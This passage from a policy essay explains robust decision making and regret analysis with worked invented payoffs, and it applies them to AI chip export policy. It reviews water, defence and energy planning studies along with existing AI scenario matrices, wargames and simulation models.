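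Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staged exports fail in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. PRIM might find a box of futures in which takeoff lasts less than a year and the government needs more than six months to stop deliveries. If the box contains 180 futures and 150 of them are failures, its coverage is 75 percent (150 of 200) and its density is 83 percent (150 of 180). Officials cannot control the length of takeoff, but they could investigate ways to stop deliveries faster.

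The payoff table has the same weakness. Staged exports earn 70 in the fast, hard-to-copy future only if the government notices in time, stops shipments and prevents buyers from using what they already have against it. If chips already delivered stay in use, or a new export rule comes too late to have any effect, the payoff might be 40. The expected value of staged exports would then be 75 − 35*p*, and they would be the best strategy only when *p* is between about 0.43 and 0.52, a range of less than ten percentage points instead of 50. If the payoff fell below 35, staged exports would not be best at any probability.

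Staged exports are robust because they can be reversed. A strategy that expands exports in steps but never withdraws them is much closer to exporting widely, only slower. Someone who looked only at the minimax-regret ranking could miss this, because without reversal the largest regret of staged exports rises from 20 to 50 but stays below 70, so they still rank first despite losing most of their advantage.

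Analysts then use what they have learned about failure to revise the strategy. The government might rent foreign customers computing power in data centres that it can supervise, instead of selling them the chips. Some customers would dislike this and buy elsewhere, so the new version might be worth 65, 50, 60 and 65 in the four futures. It is worth ten points less than the original staged exports in the slow, easy-to-copy future, but it does best whenever *p* is between about 0.36 and 0.64, a far wider range than the one for exports that the government cannot reverse. Analysts would run the revised strategy through all the futures again, look for new failures, and continue until further changes stopped helping.

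An RDM study ends by giving decision-makers figures for the remaining trade-offs, which they must then judge for themselves. In this case, they would have to decide whether being able to stop in a fast takeoff is worth giving up ten points of benefit in a slow one.

### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River Basin Study of 2012 is one of the largest applications of RDM to an official plan. The river supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states, and Mexico has a treaty right to part of the water. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river system with them, began to study whether supply could keep up with demand over the next 50 years. The Bureau first had RAND try out RDM alongside the study, then adopted it for the main analysis.

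The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining many possible sequences of river flow, some from historical and prehistoric records and some from climate models, with six scenarios for demand and two for the operation of the dams. For each future, the Bureau's planning model simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. The analysts focused mainly on two requirements. The upper states had to pass an average of 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the lower states over any ten years (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). The surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

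Scenario discovery reduced thousands of failures to short descriptions. Under existing management, the lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions had occurred in the historical record, so the system could fail without any change in the climate. They also appeared in warmer futures with up to 5 percent more rain and snow than the historical average. The upper states' failures appeared only in projections where the river's flow declined.

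The participants then designed four portfolios of projects such as desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation. One favoured reliable supply and another the environment. A third included every project in either of these, and a fourth only the projects they had in common. In the model, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of flow, and started the next project on the list whenever these fell below a threshold, rather than on a fixed date.

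No portfolio was best at everything. In futures with declining supply, the inclusive portfolio and the one focused on reliability left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, but cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well and cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. The fourth portfolio was cheaper than the inclusive one and most participants could agree on it, but it could do less to prevent shortages. The states and the Bureau then developed the options with the least regret, even though they had not agreed on a climate forecast.

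Bloom, a RAND researcher, extended the study in 2015 and measured regret as the extra water per year needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Leaving management unchanged had the highest regret when the river was low. Building everything at once had the highest regret when the river was high, because much of the investment was unnecessary. Strategies that responded to the state of the river were more balanced, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, since past flows do not reveal future ones.

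Bloom also simulated how a planner would learn in a future where water supply declines severely. In 2012 the planner gives a 25 percent chance to a severe decline and 50 percent to a milder one. By 2040 the planner is sure that supply is declining, but not which of the two declines is under way. Reversible policies are less useful if the evidence for reversing them arrives this slowly. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline is around 30 percent, the projects in all four portfolios would probably be insufficient, and the region would need larger changes such as new pricing, water markets or new technology.

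The basin had advantages that AI export policy lacks. The seven states shared a planning model, had a long physical record to test it against and had measurable objectives. Water managers also had decades to act.

### Weapons, power stations and a port

Military purchasing is closer to export policy, because both depend on what adversaries will do. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM to the mix of munitions that American aircraft should carry. They tested plans against many futures, looked for the scenarios in which the plans missed their goals, and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. RAND describes the work as a proof of concept. It is good evidence that analysts can apply RDM to a defence problem, but weak evidence that the armed forces bought better weapons as a result. A later RAND report,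 *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019), reviewed methods for a new US Air Force planning unit and highlighted RDM as suitable.

British nuclear power shows why a government might want this kind of analysis before it commits public money. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) simulated many possible futures for the power systems of Great Britain and Germany. The British results split into two groups, one in which nuclear output grew to as much as about 400 terawatt-hours and another with little or no new nuclear power. Which group a simulation fell into depended heavily on reactor construction costs, financing terms and competition from other technologies.

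Averaging the two groups gives a moderate nuclear programme that few of the simulations contain, so a plan built around the average would probably be wrong either way. A government that guarantees loans or revenue changes the financing terms and so affects which group it ends up in. The 2026 study maps the possible systems but does not compare forms of support. An RDM study would treat the support terms as a lever and construction costs as an uncertainty, then look for the construction costs at which each form of support leaves taxpayers with large losses. Researchers who have considered RDM for Britain's net-zero plans see the breadth of the subject as a major obstacle and suggest starting with small local pilots.

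*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compared RDM with a full probabilistic analysis of an investment at the Port of Los Angeles, and the two gave similar recommendations. The probabilistic analysis estimated the expected savings directly. The RDM analysis first found the conditions in which the investment would pay for itself, then calculated how likely those conditions had to be to justify the cost, and only then used the scientific evidence. It also showed which uncertainties mattered to the decision, and so where more research could help. The similar results offer some reassurance to Bayesians who worry that RDM discards information, but they come from a single investment for which scientists could supply usable probabilities.

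### How much depends on the analyst's choices?

RDM avoids an argument about probabilities, but its result can still depend on other choices the analyst makes, such as which futures to include. The range of 0.23 to 0.73 in the example came from two futures out of four. Suppose instead that a minister is certain of a fast takeoff and unsure only about copying. Restriction then beats staged exports if the chance that copying is hard exceeds one third. If the minister is certain of a slow takeoff, wide exports beat staged exports whatever the chance of easy copying. Staged exports hedge against uncertainty about the speed of takeoff, so they are much less useful to someone who feels sure of it.

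Minimax regret is especially sensitive to extreme futures. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examined its use in Britain, where officials relied on it to decide how much electricity capacity to buy several years ahead. Buying too little risks blackouts, and buying too much wastes money. Zachary proved that if the cost functions are convex (roughly, if each further step away from the best level costs at least as much as the one before), two extreme scenarios always determine the outcome. The payoff table behaves similarly, since every strategy's largest regret comes from either the fast, hard-to-copy future or the slow, easy-to-copy one. Officials could revise the middle two columns a good deal without changing the choice. Anyone who wants a particular answer therefore has a reason to argue for a more extreme scenario at one end.

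*Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for the British energy regulator Ofgem, discussed concerns about the rule. NESO, which operates Britain's energy system, later reviewed its own use of the rule for investment in the electricity network. It found that the rule might not be suitable for the new national plan and proposed robust Bayesian analysis instead. Analysts using that approach give each scenario a probability, then vary the probabilities, the costs and the scenarios. NESO counts a decision as robust if it remains the best, or close to the best, as these assumptions change. Calculating thresholds for *p* works on the same principle, so RDM and a careful Bayesian analysis can differ little in practice.

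Practitioners of RDM respond to the problem of choosing futures in two ways. They generally don't apply minimax regret on its own, and they use a computer to search for futures that would contradict their conclusions. In the study of carbon taxes and subsidies, the analysts concluded that a combination of both was the most robust policy after closely examining only six of the model's 30 uncertainties. They then ran a search algorithm on the remaining ones for most of the time they spent writing the paper, and it found no counter-example. Such a search guards against a convenient selection of futures, but it covers only the ranges people give it.

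Institutions may also resist adding futures. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper 2022) describes how the American armed services negotiate an approved set of planning scenarios. The process is long and costly, and nobody wants to reopen it afterwards, partly because a new scenario might damage the case for one service's programmes. Planners then lose sight of any uncertainty the negotiators left out. The same could easily happen in export policy, where departments' interests differ just as much. Climate planning has a similar record. *Lost in Projection*, a review of climate risk assessments, found that 53.8 percent of their general descriptions of uncertainty acknowledged that it was deep. Only two assessments, or 8.3 percent, carried this through to decisions about adaptation.

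The list of strategies can matter as much as the list of futures. Because regret measures the distance from the best available strategy, adding a new strategy can change the ranking of the old ones, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose an official adds the option of selling everything, including chipmaking equipment and model weights. It is worth 150 if takeoff is slow and copying is easy, 40 if takeoff is slow and copying is hard, 20 if takeoff is fast and copying is easy, and 0 if takeoff is fast and copying is hard. Its largest regret is 90, so it would not be chosen under minimax regret. But it raises the best payoff in the slow, easy-to-copy future from 90 to 150, which raises the regret of staged exports there from 15 to 75. The largest regret of wide exports is still 70, so wide exports now rank above staged exports under minimax regret, although no payoff of either has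 changed.

In this example, only an extreme new option would change the winner, one with a payoff above 145 where the old maximum was 90. The order of the losing strategies changes much more easily. Restriction and wide exports are tied at 70, and a new option worth 95 in the slow, easy-to-copy future would put restriction behind.

Defenders of regret can argue that the new option is relevant because it shows how much a country could have gained. That is hard to accept if the cabinet would never sell model weights. A more practical reply is to use absolute standards alongside regret. If a payoff of 50 or more is acceptable, staged exports are acceptable in all four futures, wide exports in three and restriction in two, whatever other options are on the list. The Colorado study used an absolute standard when it set a minimum level of 1,000 feet for Lake Mead. Such standards need a good reason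 behind them, however, and a minimum acceptable lead in AI is harder to justify than a minimum lake level.

The most serious problem is that the model may leave out an important relationship, which would then be missing from all 23,508 runs. The payoff table, for example, treats each future as fixed, although rivals may respond to whatever strategy the exporter chooses. Analysts can reduce the danger by using several models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from published climate research and calculated the best policy under each. It then tested all 100 policies across a range of possible futures and selected the one whose largest regret was smallest. Accounting for disagreement between the models led to a policy with faster emissions cuts. This method covers only disagreements that researchers have already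 modelled, so it does not correct mistakes that all the models share.

For AI, the limits that seem most sensible are the most dangerous. The tax and subsidy study capped the spread of new technologies at the fastest rate on record, which was reasonable for energy because power stations take years to build. A similar cap in a model of AI progress could exclude a fast takeoff, and the analysts would then report that restriction is rarely worthwhile.

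Building a suitable model is also expensive, often too expensive for the people who could use RDM. Practitioners have proposed cheaper versions that rely on models built quickly from expert judgement. They also acknowledge that they have evaluated the method only in some laboratory experiments and a few field trials, so there is little evidence yet on how much it improves real government decisions.

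## Has anyone applied robust planning to AI strategy?

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies every step of RDM to a national AI strategy or an export policy. Several authors have compared strategies across a handful of futures described in words. These scenarios deal with export policy but contain almost no calculations. Since late 2025 researchers have also built computer models, mostly of neighbouring problems such as nuclear proliferation and agreements to slow AI down.

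### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The fullest attempt is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, was in office when the United States introduced its advanced-chip controls in 2022. Feldman, a law student, had built AI systems for the government. They observe that people who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Either policy could waste resources or lose the country its lead if its assumptions are wrong.

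They turn these assumptions into three questions with two answers each. Will AI reach superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", hitting limits for a while and doing much better at some tasks than others? Does a leading model depend on hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce, or can rivals catch up easily by stealing model weights, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one (distillation) or making clever use of older chips? And is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances? The answers combine into eight worlds, each with its own implications for exports.

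| World | AI | Catching up | China | Implied export policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Controls as tight as officials can enforce, on every layer of the chip supply chain |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Secure access for allies and partners; close protection of chips, weights and talent |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
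| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Spread safe systems abroad before cheap Chinese ones take hold |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep controls that slow China, but not at the expense of deployment elsewhere |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Welcome partners, keep critical parts at home, put safety before speed |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance data centres abroad and license or open-source safe models; controls do little and may backfire |
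| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default, as in the contest over 5G |

The advice reverses most sharply between Worlds One and Seven. In World One, the government might need a second Manhattan Project, with military-style secrecy. In World Seven, secrecy achieves little, and the United States may do better to give away safe versions of its models so that they run on American or allied platforms. China is racing in both worlds, so a minister who knew only that could not tell whether to tighten or relax the controls.

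Changing one answer at a time shows that chip controls depend most on how hard it is to catch up. If catching up becomes easy, the controls go from essential to a way of buying time when superintelligence is possible, and from valuable to possibly harmful when it is not. The type of AI matters less as long as catching up stays hard. In World Five, the government would keep the controls but take more care not to obstruct sales to other countries.

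China's strategy is harder to assess, because Sullivan and Feldman mention export controls by name only in the four worlds where China is racing. In the others they discuss access for allies, the protection of American technology and the spread of American systems, but not what should happen to chip licences. This omission matters because China may not be racing now. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)*, it is far from clear that the two countries are already racing, and the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race are absent. But a government could hardly assume that China will never race. Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and they warn that it might race in secret.

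The advice for most of the worlds includes computing power, energy, skilled people, basic research, manufacturing, allies, and measures against accidents and misuse. Most of these are domestic investments, which few people in the export debate oppose. The advice also usually includes supplying chips to trusted partners, but the number of partners, the pace and the types of chip vary. The robust part of the advice therefore leaves open how freely to export chips, the question that divides advocates of control and diffusion.

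### A procedure that starts from the likeliest world

To use the matrix, officials first choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each major policy makes sense in it. They then look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, particularly World One, even if they consider those worlds unlikely. Next they hedge by identifying which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved false. The National Security Council would test policies against the matrix and keep a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would track how fast the frontier advances, how fast rivals reproduce those advances, and how Chinese investment shifts, and would revise the odds of each world accordingly.

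RDM uses the same questions about failure and reversibility but in a different order, with probabilities last. The drawback of starting from a base case is that every proposal must first make sense under the most likely combination of answers, which can still be unlikely. For example, if three answers are independent and officials give each a 60 percent chance, the combination has a 22 percent chance.

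The invented payoffs from the discussion of regret show how this could go wrong. Suppose the base case is a slow takeoff in which copying is easy, where wide exports are worth 90 and staged exports 75. Wide exports then pass the first test more comfortably. Staged exports give up 15 points in the base case but gain 50 if takeoff is fast and copying is hard. If those are the only two futures considered, staged exports have the higher expected payoff when the chance of the fast one is above about 23 percent. Sullivan and Feldman would have officials look for exactly this kind of hedge, but their procedure includes no way to judge whether it justifies giving up 15 points. Its only threshold for changing course is the point at which another world starts to look most likely, which would be 50 percent in this example.

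The essay ends with the procedure. It does not test any actual policy against all eight worlds or recommend an overall strategy, so it is more a proposal for robust planning than an example of it.

### Three camps and a marathon

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) does choose a strategy. Webster, an energy and security specialist at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, sorts the debate by what people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the article as human-level intelligence. Sprinters think AGI is imminent and will give whoever gets it first a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another, but they don't expect AGI before 2030 and think it may never arrive. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and worry about a bubble.

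The camps also disagree about chips. Sprinters would hoard advanced chips and impose a strict embargo on China. They would pay for the race by delaying or scrapping other programmes, possibly including the next American fighter aircraft and attack submarine. Marathoners would build a long-term network of AI partners, giving India a special place, and would prioritise running models for users over training ever larger ones. Skeptics might regard allied chip controls as counterproductive, because they want China to overspend on AI.

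Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now because the government can scale it up or down as events require. The skeptics' approach saves the most money if they are right, but if they are wrong, the United States must either accept Chinese domination or spend more on catching up than either of the other camps would have spent. Webster makes a regret argument without numbers, comparing what each camp would lose by being wrong and preferring the one whose mistakes seem easiest to correct.

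The answer could change, however, depending on how long it takes to switch strategies and how long takeoff lasts. The marathoners would put smaller data centres close to users, and the government could not quickly turn these into the huge campuses that sprinters want for training. Webster suggests preparing a site for such a campus as a hedge, but does not estimate how long the switch would take. If it took three years and takeoff lasted one, the flexible strategy would fail in the same way as the skeptics' strategy, but at greater expense. Webster also thought in August 2025 that AGI was unlikely in the near term. METR has since measured an acceleration at Anthropic that weakens this premise, so by Webster's own reasoning the recommendation should be reviewed.

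One hedge for sprinters who fear a bubble is to share the cost with partners by loosening chip controls on the Middle East and encouraging data centres abroad. Webster acknowledges that Chinese companies might then get access to the chips the embargo was meant to deny them. This hedge against overspending on AI would thus increase the risk of losing the race. An RDM analyst would catch such conflicts by adding the hedge to the strategy and testing the whole package again.

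Like Sullivan and Feldman, Webster lists steps that make sense in every scenario, including more energy, access to skilled workers and caution about tariffs on trusted partners' goods. The overlap between their lists is some evidence that these steps are robust. But neither article weighs the steps against a budget, and almost any useful investment looks robust if its cost is ignored. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness (2026)* points out that a broad set of AI scenarios will produce a list of desirable capabilities well beyond what governments can afford.

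### RAND's scenarios and the advice to assume the worst

RAND developed RDM, but its best-known papers on AI strategy use other methods. Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) surveys existing strategy documents and sets out six archetypal strategies. A ChatGPT-written summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, is a weak source, but it lists the strategies' aims as technological leadership, rapid adoption at home, a central place in the world's AI networks, safety, shared benefits for Americans and shared benefits for the world. The strategy aimed at technological leadership resembles a frontier-first strategy, and the one aimed at a central place in AI networks resembles an adoption-first strategy.

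Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps that could begin a full strategy. In everyday planning, this means steps that officials expect to be glad they took, whatever happens. Very few policies could meet the RDM definition, which would require zero regret in every future, so that no other use of the same money would have done better in any of them.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, also describes eight scenarios for AGI itself. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) gives three examples. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain, above all China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. Sullivan and Feldman's matrix does not include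 this last scenario, because in the matrix progress can stop when the technology reaches its limits but not when governments stop it. The difference matters to an exporter because a worldwide halt might depend on knowing where all the chips had gone.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay for the *Foreign Affairs* website, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders should prepare for events that could force a change of strategy this decade, whether they are optimistic or doubtful about AI. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a recent administration's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends in advance, but they mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take.

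"Assume the worst" is good advice about preparation, but it is ambiguous as a rule for choosing an export policy because each policy has a different worst case. In the invented payoff table, wide exports do worst if takeoff is fast and copying is hard, while restriction does worst if takeoff is slow and copying is easy. Someone who considers only a sudden superintelligence will therefore test the case for exporting much more severely than the case for restriction.

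A later RAND proposal is closer to the spirit of robust planning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. They would not try to win the race or slow it down. An RDM study could test this strategy against alternatives, but its designers would first have to define "disaster" precisely enough to identify one by computer.

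### Europe's scenarios, and the futures that were left out

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has documented its method more fully than anyone else in this group. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research brings rapid progress and whether one actor or many develop advanced AI.

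The team began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept the nine that seemed most important and most independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with comments from 20 outside experts. It chose not to say how likely each story was.

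Listing the 512 combinations resembles the start of an RDM study, but the methods then diverge. In RDM, a computer can test a policy against all 512. People can read ten stories but not 512, so the Centre for Future Generations ruled some combinations out. It excluded an arms race without automated AI research, for example, because it thought AI would probably not become a national-security priority without the rapid gains that such research brings. That rule removes a quarter of the combinations. Another removes cases in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The team did not think these cases unlikely but considered misuse more relevant to policy. Together the two rules eliminate 224 of the 512.

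Both exclusions matter for exports. In Sullivan and Feldman's Worlds Five and Seven, China races even though AI stays bounded, which comes close to the arms race that the European team ruled out. The definitions differ somewhat, since bounded AI might still speed up research threefold. The other exclusion matters because an adoption-first strategy looks best in futures where open models spread and do little harm. If tested only on the remaining scenarios, that strategy would seem riskier than it may be.

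The scenarios include numerical indicators, such as the growth of training runs (initially by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off) and how well AI performs research tasks. These figures are illustrative, so they can't be used to predict what a policy would achieve. The Plateau scenario is also out of date. In Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, it has progress levelling off by late 2026, when progress was actually accelerating. A later plateau is still possible, but anyone using the scenario now would have to change its dates.

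Britain has also published AI scenarios, set in 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has written scenarios that range from a slowdown to accelerating progress, and says the evidence cannot rule any of them out. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) uses the OECD's work to design a system of controls for public bodies that should remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, but says nobody has tested the system empirically. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a workshop in Canada whose participants concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. None of this work compares export strategies.

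### What people do when they play the race

Strategy games, unlike written scenarios, include opponents who make their own decisions. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An outside specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

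The facilitators reported that several teams often reached the goal at the same time. Players commonly stole model weights or algorithmic secrets. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it, and made the world less stable. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their system. Government policy was usually slow and reactive. Players reached agreements to slow down, generally after governments intervened, but had trouble trusting them, and deception was common.

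These results should worry both sides of the export debate. Theft and simultaneous finishes suggest that a frontier-first strategy might produce only a short lead, and the military attacks suggest that other countries might stop a country with a clear lead from benefiting from it. But the 43 games were not independent tests, because the same people ran them under largely the same rules. If those rules make theft easy, theft will be common. The findings are also the facilitators' recollections, not a count of how each strategy fared. They are useful for identifying failures to include in a model, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often those failures would happen.

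RAND runs a larger programme of shorter games. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions in one year, covering nine crises on the way to AGI, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or an average of at least 13 players per session. RAND uses them to find out which decisions, capabilities and plans officials would need in such a crisis. With about six sessions per crisis, organisers could compare how different groups respond to the same event, but they would need many more sessions to learn whether one export policy leads to better results than another.

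### Has anybody built the computer model?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. Several studies published since then do part of what an RDM analyst would do.

The closest study in form is *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation (2025)*, which combines three paths of AI growth with different policies and calculates a risk score for each combination. With no new policy, the score is 0.17 if AI growth is limited, 0.26 if it is disruptive and 0.40 if it is transformative. A very large investment in detecting secret weapons programmes cuts the score by 98 percent on the limited path but only 49 percent on the disruptive one. On the transformative path, governing the growth of AI itself becomes essential. The study also varies its assumptions and reports that two of the less important ones still change the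 ten-year score by about 40 percent. Numerical results like these show how quickly a policy loses its effect as AI speeds up, which a verbal description could not.

*GPS-Bench (2026)*, a test of how well AI can automate policy analysis, is the closest in subject. In one case study, AI agents played 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese laboratories, TSMC and the European Union. Most of the actors came to favour "calibrating" the controls. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep them, because they justified its drive for self-reliance. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. Over ten rounds of persuasion, the agents changed position only once in 370 opportunities when the Chinese model DeepSeek played the parts, and 13 times in 390 when Qwen, another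 Chinese model, did. This may reflect how faithfully language models stick to an assigned role more than how stubborn governments are. The case study also examines one set of controls under one history, and does not measure which policy would do best across many possible histories.

*Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models agreements to restrain AI. In its main scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The nearest follower is six months behind. These inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and are illustrations, not estimates. The study repeats its main results for a 36-month takeoff, but an RDM study would include hundreds of takeoff lengths, combined with different lags and chances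 of catastrophe.

*Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* models the costs and benefits of releasing open-weight AI, using inputs that depend partly on American and Chinese policy. It points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, a limit that any model of exports would need to include. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness (2025)* simulates the American and Chinese economies over 20 years by extrapolating curves fitted to data from 2014 to 2023. It tests a scenario in which growth in China's use of AI ends up 20 percent above the baseline. Such smooth extrapolation does not allow for a fast takeoff.

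At RAND, Root (2026) uses game theory to calculate the payoffs to players in a race for AGI in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) varies the cost of AI accidents and misuse across four intermediate scenarios and examines how this affects nations' net benefits.

The table compares the scenarios, games and models that come closest to RDM. None of them seems to compute regret.

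| Work | Futures | Measure of success | Search for failures | Revised strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | 8 worlds | Broad national aims | Left to officials | Left to officials |
| Webster | 3 camps | Cost of being wrong, in words | By argument | Suggests hedges, does not retest |
| Centre for Future Generations | 10 endings | Two illustrative indicators | Left to users | No |
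| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 43 games | Facilitators' judgement | Recurring crises | No |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* | 3 growth paths, varied assumptions | Risk score | Sensitivity tests | Compares fixed policies |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | 2 takeoff lengths | Chance of catastrophe | Limited | Compares forms of restraint |

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* goes furthest in recommending RDM by name, as a way for governments to choose which emergency capabilities to build. It suggests favouring capabilities that are valuable in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. It also argues that applying existing planning methods to AI requires little new beyond a broad set of scenarios. That may be true for choosing emergency capabilities, but for export policy, someone would also have to build a model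 that connects a decision about chips to its results several years later.

### Is a matrix enough?

A matrix may be all anyone needs in the early stages of a debate. An official can use one in an afternoon, with no data and at almost no cost. People who favour a policy have to say which future they have in mind. If two ministers disagree about exports because one expects superintelligence and the other does not, Sullivan and Feldman's three questions will quickly reveal it.

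But it will not expose every hidden assumption. Huang and Amodei could give the same answers to all three questions and still disagree about chip sales, because they disagree about what the sales would do to China's own industry. In the matrix, the difficulty of catching up is a fact about the world, but it is partly a result of the export policy under discussion. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American decisions can shift the axes "at least on the margins", but shifting them is the main purpose of export controls.

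A matrix also can't show how often a strategy fails or what would make it fail less. A simple model of staged exports, with invented ranges, illustrates how simulation can show both. Takeoff lasts up to 36 months. Officials take up to 12 months to recognise that it has begun, then six months to stop deliveries. The strategy fails if takeoff ends before deliveries stop. If the simulated futures are spread evenly across these ranges, the strategy fails in a third of them, because deliveries take an average of 12 months to stop, a third of the maximum takeoff time. If officials could stop deliveries in three months instead of six, the strategy would fail in a quarter of the futures. Halving the maximum recognition delay would have the same effect, so a government could compare the cost of faster enforcement with the cost of better intelligence.

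In a matrix, staged exports would work when takeoff is slow and fail when it is fast, and neither improvement would change that. But the calculated failure rate depends on which futures the analyst chooses to simulate, so it is not a probability. If the analyst assumes that takeoff lasts at most 18 months, the original strategy fails in two thirds of the futures, even though the strategy is the same. The failure rate is most useful for comparing strategies over the same set of futures and for finding the point at which each one fails.

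### What a full study would have to include

A full study of AI exports would need at least three accounts of AI progress: continued acceleration, a slowdown caused by bottlenecks in research, and rapid technical progress that economies and armies take decades to absorb. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, the climate study that tested policies across 100 model structures, suggests how to combine them. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure, where scientists have some basis for probabilities, and applies minimax regret only across the structures, on which scientists disagree. An AI study could do the same, which would answer at least some of the Bayesians' objections.

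The model would also have to separate the ways rivals catch up. Chip controls limit training and use but do little about stolen or published weights. Combining loose chip sales with strict security for weights might do well in some futures where the opposite combination fails, but analysts could not see this in a model with a single setting for "ease of catching up".

The model should cover foreign customers in similar detail. It should estimate how many turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States refuses them, how long they stay with those suppliers, and how much computing power the exporter can still withdraw after delivering the chips. It should also include the delays in recognising a change and acting on it. Because rivals and buyers will respond to the policy, at least some versions of the model must include their responses.

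The study should report its measures of success separately, including the American lead, market share, export revenue, the computing power available to each side and the risk of a serious accident. Combining them into one score would hide the disagreement over which of them the policy is meant to serve. The computing would cost little, since five strategies, three accounts of progress and 2,000 futures make only 30,000 runs, and free software can already draw the samples and search for failures. Most of the cost would come from getting officials and experts to agree on the model's inputs.

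Finally, the analysts would have to check the model against the record, although AI export controls are only a few years old. A reasonable first test would be to start the model in 2022, with what people knew then, and see whether its futures include what followed. China's chip industry mastered advanced production but could not expand it as planned, Chinese developers trained a strong AI model on deliberately weakened chips, and the Chinese government restricted purchases of better chips when Washington allowed their sale.

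## When is it worth waiting, and when is it worth paying to keep options open?

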